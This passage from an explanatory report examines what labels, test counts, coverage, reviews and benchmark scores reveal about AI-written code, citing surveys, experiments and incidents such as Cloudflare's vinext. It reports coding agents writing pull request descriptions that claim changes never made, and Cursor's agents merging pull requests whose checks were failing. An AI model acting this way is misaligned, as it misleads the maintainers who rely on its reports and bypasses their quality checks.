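In July 2026, d was 5.32% for the widely used packages. Nobody knows a, but the formula gives the result for any assumed value:

| Commits that are AI-written | AI-written among those without a label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 47% |

A missing label halves the chance that AI wrote a given commit if AI writes only a tenth of all commits, but barely changes it if AI writes half of them. New projects are probably closer to the second case. Hora and Robbes cite estimates that close to 30% of all GitHub projects and 76% of new ones use coding agents. These figures describe how many projects use agents, not how much of the code agents write, but they suggest that someone looking at a new package should expect AI involvement with or without a label.

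A missing label is stronger evidence that an agent didn't write the code if the reader knows how the project uses agents. For example, if all agent work at a company goes through Copilot's cloud agent, a commit under a person's name is reasonably good evidence that the agent didn't write it. But outsiders looking at a public package seldom know which tools its developers use or which settings they chose.

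### One label for autocomplete and whole features

VS Code's broadest setting gave the same trailer to a commit with one autocompleted line and a commit that an AI had written in full. Claude Code's trailer names the model but doesn't show how much of the code it wrote. Kernel developers argued in 2025 about how much AI help contributors should have to disclose. LWN reported a suggestion that contributors disclose any algorithm AI creates for them, but the developers hadn't reached a consensus.

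Unleash, a company that makes software for switching product features on and off, tried a more detailed label. Its developers marked pull requests on a five-step scale from late September 2025, and Unleash's *What does AI-assisted development look like in a big open source project?* gives the results for 285 of them:

| AI involvement | Pull requests | Share | Median lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 42.8% | 19 |
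| Minor | 42 | 14.7% | 103 |
| Equal | 65 | 22.8% | 85 |
| Mostly AI | 47 | 16.5% | 58 |
| Entirely AI | 9 | 3.2% | 74 |

A simple "AI-assisted" label would cover 163 of these pull requests, only 9 of which were written entirely by AI. The label would also be a poor guide to risk. Unleash's example of a change written entirely by AI is the removal of a feature switch, which was requested in one sentence and which the AI could do by following existing patterns. The pull requests with minor AI help were typically larger, and some restructured more than 10,000 lines.

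Unleash's developers used the five steps to rate who designed the solution, not who wrote the code. If a developer described the solution to the AI in enough detail, the change counted as mostly human even when the AI had typed all of it. This rating may be more useful to a reviewer, but another project could label the same commit as AI-written. The results also come from one company, where a person reviewed every pull request.

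Ryabitsev (2026) suggested a compromise for the kernel, in which the label lists the jobs AI did, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". A reviewer who saw that the same model had written both the code and its tests would have reason to write new tests. But neither this format nor the usual trailers record whether anyone read the code. The tool library's history would look the same if the volunteer had spent a day studying the loan pages instead of scrolling past them.

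## How developers judge code they are told AI wrote

An AI label can make software safer only if it changes how people act. A maintainer might read a labelled pull request more slowly, run the code before merging it, or reject it. In surveys, many developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. But in experiments that change only the label, the effect is often small or undetectable, and few of them measure whether the label helps anyone find a flaw.

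### What reviewers say they do

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. They asked matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests, defining the latter as those generated mainly by an AI system. About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests.

Most developers surveyed (64.9%) said they start out trusting AI-authored changes less than human-authored ones, while 24.3% trust both equally and 10.9% trust the AI-authored ones more. Asked what most often convinces them that they have checked enough to approve a change, 41.0% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human work, but only 23.8% did for AI work. Their own reasoning through the critical cases was the choice of 28.5% for human work and 55.2% for AI work. Yet more developers run or inspect the tests when AI wrote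 the code (65.0%) than when a human did (52.1%). They seem to use tests to look for problems in AI-written code without accepting a pass as proof that there are none.

Respondents also said what they would do if one part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time. If a human wrote the change, 19.4% would block it until somebody resolved the doubt, and 19.8% would approve it and note the doubt. If AI wrote it, 43.9% would block it and 5.5% would approve it with a note.

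A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reports survey results on changes that had already passed the automated checks. The table shows the share of respondents who were likely or very likely to accept such a change without further explanation, for six of the survey's eight types of change.

| Type of change | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
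| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for restructuring code, where automated checks can miss a change in behaviour that no test covers. For security-sensitive code, 78.2% of respondents gave AI and human authors the same rating, since hardly anyone would accept code from either without an explanation.

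These figures probably overstate the effect of authorship. In both papers, people were always asked about human work first, which encouraged them to contrast it with AI work. In the companion paper, the question about AI work also mentioned additional human explanation, and Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps there as upper bounds. The two papers appear to draw on the same 239 people, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

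Respondents also had to imagine their own examples. A respondent might picture a colleague's bug fix as the human-authored change and a stranger's 3,000-line rewrite as the AI-authored one. That respondent's answers would then reflect the size of the change and who sent it, as well as the use of AI.

### Changing only the label

Experiments avoid this problem by showing people the same code with different labels. In an early example, *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 computer science students reviewed real pull requests from C and C++ projects while in a brain scanner. The same change could appear to come from a man, a woman or a machine. Students were less likely to accept changes labeled as the machine's, though Rahman and colleagues describe the association as small. Students saw each pull request for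 only 25 seconds, and the "machine" was an automated repair tool that predated coding agents.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) tracked reviewers' eye movements and found that they reviewed patches differently depending on the stated source. Participants were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool, so they didn't simply distrust machines.

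The clearest evidence of a penalty for using AI comes from an experiment at a large Chinese technology company. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 1,026 engineers rated the same Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that their rating of that engineer's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale when they thought AI had helped, a drop of 9%, or 0.31 standard deviations. Ratings of the code itself did not differ significantly.

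The penalty came from engineers who had not adopted the company's AI tool, whose ratings of the author's competence fell by 0.90 points. Ratings from engineers who used the tool showed no significant change. Ratings fell more for female authors (0.83 points) than for male authors (0.41). Gai, one of the researchers, said in HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'* that male engineers face no penalty, but the 0.41-point drop suggests they face a smaller one.

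*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same penalty at Microsoft and found none. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly assigned each piece a fictional author, either a junior or a principal engineer, and a commit message stating whether that author had used AI.

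On the researchers' standardised scale, AI use lowered the author's competence rating by 0.034, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.130 to a rise of 0.061. A penalty as large as the one in China would be a drop of about 0.28, well outside that range. The AI label also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or on the number of comments reviewers left. Reviewers did respond to seniority, rating principal engineers 0.178 higher for competence and their code 0.148 higher for effectiveness. They also judged identical code to be less secure when told a junior engineer had written it.

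In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured whether reviewers make the right decision, which ratings don't show. They asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as coming from a person or from AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often participants accepted incorrect revisions or rejected correct ones, but they accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. That could be a problem for agents' code if it is harder to follow than people's, though long pull requests aren't necessarily complex.

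Authorship labels swayed some people choosing between security patches. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, each with two fixes. GPT-4o had written one fix and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, and both compiled and passed the relevant tests. After the participants chose one, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again.

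Some participants switched to the fix they now thought a human had written, and a few said this was why. Most ignored the information. The study can't show whether switching made the software more or less secure, because it measured only which fix people preferred.

### Why the surveys and experiments disagree

One possible explanation is that people misreport their own behavior. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the picture of a pull request's author, but only 2% reported doing so. Reviewers may be no better at reporting how an AI label affects them.

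Records of real reviews only partly support the claim that developers are more cautious with AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a formal review from someone other than the author. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with such traces, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may be due to a few prolific contributors whose work gets little review. Either way, reviewers were no more likely to review AI-assisted work than other work.

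When people do review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The reviewers may have been more cautious, or the AI-generated code may have had more problems to discuss. Neither set of records can isolate the effect of a label, because the code differed too.

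Familiarity with AI explains the difference between the Chinese company and Microsoft fairly well. After a year, only 41% of the Chinese company's engineers had used its AI tool, and those who had used it imposed no detectable penalty. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. The result also fits signalling theory. If nearly every engineer uses AI, a label for AI use reveals almost nothing about an engineer's ability, while a job title still distinguishes some engineers from others.

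But familiarity doesn't explain the trust gap in the survey. Most respondents had reviewed many AI-authored pull requests, and the gap was only slightly smaller among those with more exposure, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers may learn different things from using AI than from reviewing other people's AI-written code. An engineer at Microsoft decides when to use an AI tool and sees it save time, while an open-source maintainer may know AI mainly from unsolicited pull requests that somebody else generated in minutes.

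The AI's role may also matter. The label at Microsoft described AI as assisting with code generation, so a human author was still responsible for the code. The survey covered work done mostly by AI, and the share of respondents who would stop reviewing because ownership was unclear rose from 14.6% for human work to 29.3% for AI work. The students in Huang and colleagues' study, who rejected the machine's changes more often, also saw no human author.

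The other experiments fit this pattern less well. Engineers at the Chinese company penalised authors who had used AI only as an assistant. Butler and colleagues also cite thirteen experiments, on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing, in which people who disclosed using AI lost trust. In that research, participants trusted them even less than an AI system that did the same task alone. To settle the question for code, an experiment would need to keep the code the same while varying both whether AI was used and what role it played.

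Some reviewers may have missed the AI label. At Microsoft, the author's name, photo and title were in a header that stayed on the screen, while the sentence about AI came at the end of the commit message. This could partly explain why seniority had an effect and AI use did not. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code and 7 of 236 on the rest, so at least some noticed the label, but Butler and colleagues didn't check how many.

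As a rough calculation, suppose that reviewers who noticed the label imposed a penalty of 0.28, as in China, and the rest imposed none. The average penalty would be 0.14 if half of the reviewers noticed, just outside the confidence interval, and 0.11 if 40% did, which is inside it. So unless nearly half of the reviewers or more noticed the label, the experiment can't rule out a penalty of 0.28 among those who did.

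None of these explanations covers every result, but labels seem to matter most when reviewers have little other information. Huang and colleagues' students had 25 seconds, and Iannone and colleagues' participants had to choose between two patches that both passed the tests. The engineers in China knew almost nothing about the author except whether AI had helped, and they marked down the author's competence. Survey respondents saw no code. If so, the stranger who finds the tool library's package would react more strongly to an AI label than a maintainer who reads the code, though these experiments studied reviewers, not people choosing what to install.

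### Whether a label helps reviewers catch flaws

Rejecting more AI-written code doesn't necessarily make a project safer. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 pull requests, 20 of them flawed. Without labels, she rejects 10 flawed ones and 10 sound ones and merges the other 80. If all 100 were labeled as AI-written, she might become more suspicious without reviewing them more carefully, and reject a fifth of those 80 more or less at random. Or she might run the code in each of the 80 and find five of the 10 flawed ones she had missed.

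| Response to the label | Merged | Flawed among those merged | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| More suspicion, same checking | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| More checking | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |

If reviewers only become more suspicious, the project ends up with fewer flaws because it merges less code, but each merged change is as likely to be flawed as before. The project also rejects 14 more sound contributions. Only closer checking makes a merged change more trustworthy. The survey figures on trust and blocking can't show which of these responses developers have, and neither can an experiment that records only how often people accept a change.

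The best evidence that a label can improve checking comes from a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, in which 28 students inspected and repaired code written by a language model. Only some of the students were told where the code came from. Rahman and colleagues report that telling them increased some forms of checking effort and improved some measures of performance. However, the sample was small, and the students were repairing the code, whereas reviewers usually decide whether to accept somebody else's change.

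The larger experiments don't show the same benefit for reviewers. Singh and colleagues came closest to measuring it and found no supported effect of the label on whether people accepted incorrect revisions. Butler and colleagues planted bugs but measured ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs reviewers found. On this evidence, a label may help someone already looking for errors, but there is no good reason to assume it makes ordinary code review more effective.

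Any benefit could also fade as labels become more common. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which recommends labels based on Tang and colleagues' study, warns that reviewers may stop noticing them if nearly every change has one. It adds that experienced teams with large changes and long queues may react differently over time. It therefore advises teams to measure how reviewers behave and what they repair, not just how many changes have labels.

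A label might be more useful with additional information. Asked which two things would most help them review an AI-authored change efficiently, 35.6% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents chose a summary of what AI had generated and what a person had edited. A statement from someone who could explain and maintain the code was chosen by 33.9%. For human-authored changes, the figures were 11.7% and 16.3%. In the tool library's pull request, the volunteer could have written that she had tried the login page but hadn't read the code for the loan pages, which would have given a reviewer a specific place to look. The survey measured only preferences, not whether such statements help people find flaws.

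Labels can also harm the people who use them honestly. Çıtak reports a separate survey of 919 engineers at the Chinese company, in which 61% of those who expected little or no damage to their manager's opinion of them had adopted the AI tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a lot. Women and older engineers expected slightly more damage. In the HR Reporter interview, Gai argued against making people disclose their AI use, because some would avoid the tools and others would lie. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, a Canadian organisation, disagreed in the same article, saying openness was still important for now.

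Such a penalty, like Aseprite's ban on AI-written code, gives contributors a reason not to label their code as AI-written. Reviewers may then check an honest contributor's labelled change more closely and let an unlabelled one through, even if an agent wrote both.

### Overconfidence in one's own code

The experiments on labels measure how people judge somebody else's code. People who use AI also have to judge their own results, and they can be more confident than they should be that their code is secure. A developer might distrust a stranger's AI-written pull request and still trust what an AI tool has just produced for them.

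The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. The group with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but was more confident that its code was secure. A buyer who relied on the developers' own assurances would therefore have preferred the less secure group's work.

Sandoval and colleagues may have found no significant difference in security because their tasks were different. An assistant could make some kinds of code more secure and others less secure. But even if both groups wrote similarly secure code, that wouldn't show that people judged their code accurately. To detect overconfidence, a study has to compare people's beliefs about their code with the results of tests or attacks.

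Both experiments used tools that predate current coding agents, which could either strengthen or weaken the effect on confidence. Agents can run tests and fix some of the flaws that scanners report, so greater confidence may sometimes be justified. But someone who asks an agent for a whole application may never read the code, and may have little besides the agent's report to judge it by. The tool library's volunteer, for example, had 48 passing tests and a clean scan to reassure her when she merged the pull request.

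An experiment could test whether an agent's test and scan results help developers judge the security of its code. Developers would build an application with an agent, then estimate the chance that a tester could break into it. Only half would see the agent's results before answering. If seeing the results lowered the estimates equally for applications the tester broke into and those the tester didn't, the results would have made developers more confident without helping them tell the two apart.

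## What test counts, coverage figures and benchmark scores show

Besides test counts like the tool library's 48, makers often publish a coverage figure, which is the share of the code that runs during the tests. Companies that sell coding agents publish benchmark scores, which buyers may read as claims about the code the agents will write. All these figures can be accurate even when the software has a serious flaw.

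### Full coverage of an insecure function

Suppose an agent writes this Python function for a company's billing site:

```python
def get_invoice(user, number):
    if user is None:
        raise NotLoggedIn()
    invoice = invoices.get(number)
    if invoice is None:
        raise NotFound()
    return invoice
```

The function rejects requests from visitors who haven't logged in, looks up the invoice by its number, and returns an error if the invoice doesn't exist. The agent also writes three tests. In the first, a visitor who hasn't logged in requests invoice 7 and gets the login error. In the second, a customer called Alice requests invoice 999, which doesn't exist, and gets the missing-invoice error. In the third, Alice requests invoice 7, which is hers, and receives it.

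All three tests pass. Together they run all six lines inside the function and try both outcomes of each "if", so coverage is 100%. But another customer, Bob, can also read invoice 7, because the function never checks whose invoice it is. The tool library's loan pages have the same flaw.

Coverage can't reveal a missing check, because it counts only the lines that exist. It can even favour the insecure version. Suppose the agent had added these two lines before the last one:

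```python
    if invoice.owner != user:
        raise NotFound()
```

The same three tests would run the first new line but not the second, since none of them includes a request for someone else's invoice. Coverage would drop to 87.5% (seven of eight lines), so anyone choosing between the two versions by coverage would pick the one that leaks invoices.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing is a stronger measure. A tool makes a copy of the program with one small fault, for example by deleting a line or changing "is None" to "is not None", and runs the tests on it. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the fault. The tool repeats this with many faults, and the mutation score is the share of them that the tests catch.

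Unlike coverage, the mutation score depends on whether the tests check results. If Alice's test requested invoice 7 and ignored what came back, coverage would still be 100%. But the tests would also pass on a copy of the program that returned nothing instead of the invoice, and that uncaught fault would show that her test checks nothing.

Mutation testing would also improve the tests for the secure version. If the tool removed the ownership check, the three tests would miss the fault, showing the developer that she needs a test in which Bob requests Alice's invoice. The insecure version has no ownership check to remove. Its three tests would catch any fault that reversed a condition, removed an error or returned nothing, so its mutation score could be 100% as well. Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults planted in existing code, so someone who knows that invoices are private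 would still have to notice that the check is missing.

### Tests that agents write

By this measure, agents' tests are at least as good as people's. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared the two and found these averages:

| Who wrote the tests | Number of tests | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 503 | 90.5% | 75.2% |
| Cursor | 210 | 87.5% | 64.7% |
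| Codex | 58 | 75.5% | 54.6% |
| People | 752 | 73.0% | 56.6% |

The agents' mutation scores averaged 8.3 points higher than people's (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 13.7). Coverage overstated how well both the agents' and people's tests detected faults. Claude's tests, for example, ran 90.5% of the lines but missed a quarter of the planted faults.

The number of tests was a poor guide to how many faults they caught. Codex's 58 tests caught nearly as large a share of the faults as the human average of 752, though a few very large human test suites may have raised that average. Among the agents, more tests went with a higher score, but with diminishing returns. Claude wrote almost nine times as many tests as Codex and scored about 21 points higher.

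Counting assertions, the lines in a test that state what the result should be, doesn't solve the problem. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) studied 2,232 test-related commits in real projects and found that agents' tests had a higher density of assertions than people's and raised coverage by about as much as people's did. It left open whether those assertions catch more faults. In the mutation study, Codex had the highest density of assertions and the lowest mutation score, while Claude had the lowest density of the three agents and the highest score.

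Agents also tend to use more mocks, which are stand-ins that give prepared answers in place of real components, such as a database. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but they can hide faults. Suppose the billing site restricted access by querying the database only for invoices that belong to the current user. A test with a mock that always returned invoice 7 would pass whether or not the query included that condition. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories and found that agents were more likely than other authors to change tests and to add mocks to them. The study didn't establish how many of those mocks were unnecessary or harmful.

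### Descriptions that don't match the code

An agent usually writes the pull request's description as well as its tests, and a maintainer who doesn't read every line relies on that description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with changes in 23,247 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They gave each one a score based on three questions:

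- Does the length of the description suit the size of the change?
- Did the types of file it mentions really change?
- Does its wording fit the type of task?

By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were badly mismatched. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot and 4.5% for Cursor, but under 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

Two of the researchers also judged 600 pull requests by hand. On that sample, the score had a precision of 74% and a recall of 55%. If both figures held for the whole dataset, about 550 descriptions, or 2.4%, would be badly mismatched. Readers can learn little about specific claims even from this higher figure. For example, if a description stated that only owners could open their invoices, the score wouldn't show whether the code enforced that.

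Of the 432 descriptions with at least a partial mismatch, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had never made, which was the most common problem. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text. Some of the false claims may come from unfinished work, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

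Maintainers seem to reject most pull requests with badly mismatched descriptions. They merged 28.3% of them, including only 8 of Copilot's 234, compared with 80.0% of other pull requests. As a result, they made up just 115 of the 18,397 merged pull requests (0.6%). The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people describe their changes more accurately than agents do.

### Cloudflare's vinext

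In February 2026, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare announced vinext, a replacement for the popular website-building framework Next.js. Faulkner wrote in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that he directed an AI model that wrote almost every line, at a cost of about $1,100. Vinext had over 1,700 tests of its code, 380 tests that ran it in a browser, and "coverage" of 94%, which meant that it supported 94% of Next.js's programming interface, not that the tests ran 94% of vinext's code.

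Faulkner called vinext experimental and advised caution before using it on a live site. But he also mentioned a live US government site that already used it, and wrote that every line passed "the same quality gates you'd expect from human-written code". In his usual workflow, the AI wrote a feature and its tests, and he merged the result if the tests passed. AI agents also reviewed the code.

Within days, outsiders found serious flaws. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists 24 that a researcher at the security company confirmed by hand, out of 45 that its AI had reported. Four are labelled critical, although many of the 24 share a cause. The worst could give one user another user's session. On Cloudflare's own platform, vinext kept the current request's details in storage that all requests shared. If Alice's request paused for data, Bob's could overwrite those details, and Alice's would then continue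 with Bob's login. The tests never triggered this flaw because they sent only one request at a time, but a coverage tool would still have counted the faulty lines as tested.

Another flaw resembled the missing invoice check. vinext saved responses for reuse and matched them to later requests by address, method and content, but not by user. The first user's private profile could therefore go to everyone who requested the same address. According to Hacktron, Next.js avoids this with a rule that its documentation doesn't mention, so a copy built from the documentation would leave it out.

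A third problem came from the choice of tests. Developers using Next.js can put a login check in a file called proxy.ts. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) reported that with vinext, some of these checks worked during development but silently stopped working on the live site. Next.js has tests for proxy.ts files that lack the expected function, but Cloudflare never copied them because it had copied tests feature by feature and considered this feature covered.

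All of these critics had something to gain. Hacktron sells AI security testing, and Sanglé-Ferrière's company, cubic, sells code review. Vercel develops Next.js and competes with Cloudflare. Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. But Hacktron published commands that reproduce its main findings, which makes those findings easier to trust than a count alone.

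Cloudflare mostly responded by repairing the code. Hacktron said that it never received an acknowledgement of its reports but that the issues were fixed on GitHub. Sanglé-Ferrière said that his company's patch led to further fixes and to a plan to check more than 365 directories of Next.js tests for others that Cloudflare had missed. None of this contradicts Faulkner's figures. vinext did have 1,700 tests, and those that came from Next.js were good evidence that it behaved like Next.js on the features they covered, but much weaker evidence that a site built with it was secure.

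### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, announced in January 2026 that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and had written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The post included a video of the browser and a link to the code.

Two days later, a developer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the browser wouldn't compile. A build failed with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. There were no build instructions, and Cursor's agents had merged recent pull requests even though the automated checks were failing. The developer conceded that Cursor had never explicitly claimed that the browser worked.

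Cursor soon added instructions, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison followed them and got a working browser window. Lin later gave Cursor's side in *Towards self-driving codebases*, writing that the company had never meant the browser for outside use and had expected imperfections. He described the agents' work as "almost entirely runnable". Willison's result doesn't contradict the critic's, because they tested different versions.

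GitHub showed the failing checks to anyone who looked, so a build badge would have been more informative than the headline line count. The critic then spent three days directing a single Codex agent to build another browser. It could display web pages and had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's project, according to *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026). The smaller browser relied on the operating system to draw text and images, and the two may differ in what they can do. Still, a project with 80 times as much code isn't necessarily better, and it gives a reviewer far more to read.

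### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Most benchmark scores are also based on test results. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, was a standard measure of coding ability for about a year and a half. A model receives a project and a description of a problem and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The problem counts as solved if the patch passes both the tests written for the original fix and older tests that check that it hasn't broken anything else.

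The model doesn't write the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and anyone can run them. But in February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. For example, one would fail a correct patch unless it included a function named get_annotation.

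OpenAI audited problems that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those it didn't cover. That is higher than the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other reason is that the models' training data included some of the answers. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a short hint about one problem, GPT-5.2 produced the class, the function and the new condition in the fix.

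Unfair tests lower a model's score, and remembered answers raise it. OpenAI also found that models with prior knowledge of a problem were more likely to pass the unfair tests, because they knew the missing details. A rise in the score from 75% to 81% could therefore reflect better programming or better recall.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

Even fair tests leave out much of what a maintainer considers. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

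The reviewers also assessed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR allowed for this inconsistency by dividing the models' results by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not be merged. The only problem with some was poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem.

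METR warns against treating this as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and newer models may do better. But METR also told the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking tests, which helped the models.

METR also checked for the opposite error, where tests reject a valid patch, and found it in only 1 of 27 problems. This conflicts less with OpenAI's audit than it seems to, because OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, and 27 problems are too few to give a precise rate.

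### What FrontierCode 2.0 measures

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects write the tasks and decide what they would require before merging a solution. Some requirements are blockers, and failing any of them gives a solution a score of zero. A solution that meets them all gets a weighted score that also includes lesser criteria such as readability. Hidden tests check whether the code works, other checks look for unnecessary changes, and a language model judges style.

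To catch empty tests, FrontierCode runs the agent's own tests on the code from before the fix and requires them to fail. Tests that pass on that code do not detect the problem the agent had to solve. Anyone reviewing a bug fix can do the same check.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the October version, which has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and some security patches. This version puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. Such criteria could catch omissions such as a missing ownership check, provided the maintainer who writes them thinks of it.

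| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

A model's score is the share of its solutions that clear every blocker, multiplied by the average marks of those solutions. A score of 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's solutions. If the solutions that cleared every blocker averaged 85%, their share would be about 54%. A solution can also fail even if its code works. In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote warning messages that appeared correctly, but it failed because its code would have been harder to change later.

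Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised in September that its new model scored 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. On version 2.0 it scored 23.9%. Kimi K3, the model Cognition built SWE-2 from, fell by about as much, and every model in Cognition's comparison except the top two lost at least 19 points. SWE-2's drop is therefore more likely to reflect differences between models that the older, easier tasks didn't reveal than tuning to the older version. Cognition published a result that was bad for its own product, which counts in its favour.

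Outsiders can't easily check these scores. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, though it offers to test other companies' models. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition and labels that version "Not enough info".

### When a maker's own figure is useful

A self-reported figure is most useful when other people can rerun the tests behind it and the coding agent didn't write them. Rerunning the tests guards against false or outdated numbers, but the tool library's 48 tests would pass again and still miss the flaw in the loan pages. Tests written by someone else are more likely to catch problems the agent overlooked.

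vinext's borrowed tests met both conditions. The developers of Next.js had written them for their own product, and anyone could run them. Cloudflare still chose which ones to copy, so users would also have needed to know what it had left out. SWE-bench Verified met both conditions too, until models began to learn its answers. Keeping tests secret prevents that but makes the results harder to check. An outside tester can avoid the conflict by writing new tests after the software is finished and then publishing them with the results.

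Benchmark scores are also of limited use to anyone choosing a package, because they measure how a model did on a set of tasks, not how well it wrote that package's code.

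## Cases where a signal was present and the software failed

vinext could give one user another user's login session even though its test figures were accurate. Signals that take more effort to obtain than a test count have failed too. In the cases below, the maker could point to a built-in security scan, a line-by-line review by experts, a compliance certificate or a mathematical proof.

Cases like these show how a kind of failure can happen but not how often it does, because people seldom write about reviewed or certified software unless it breaks. Three known failures could come from ten reviewed libraries or from ten thousand. Cloudflare and the developers of the Lean programming language appear here partly because they published their mistakes, so a maker with no known failures isn't necessarily more careful.

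### Lovable's scan for access rules

Applications built on Lovable, a platform that makes websites from prompts, often store their data in an outside database service such as Supabase. The visitor's browser queries that database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Supabase makes this key public by design. Protection is supposed to come from row-level security, a set of database rules that decide who may read or change each row of a table.

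If the volunteer had built the tool library's website this way, her loans table might have had either of these rules:

```sql
CREATE POLICY "read loans" ON loans
FOR SELECT USING (true);

CREATE POLICY "read own loans" ON loans
FOR SELECT TO authenticated
USING ((SELECT auth.uid()) = member_id);
```

The condition in the first rule is always true, so anyone can read every loan. The second rule lets a logged-in member read a loan only if her ID matches the one stored with it. A member looking at her own loans would see the same page with either rule.

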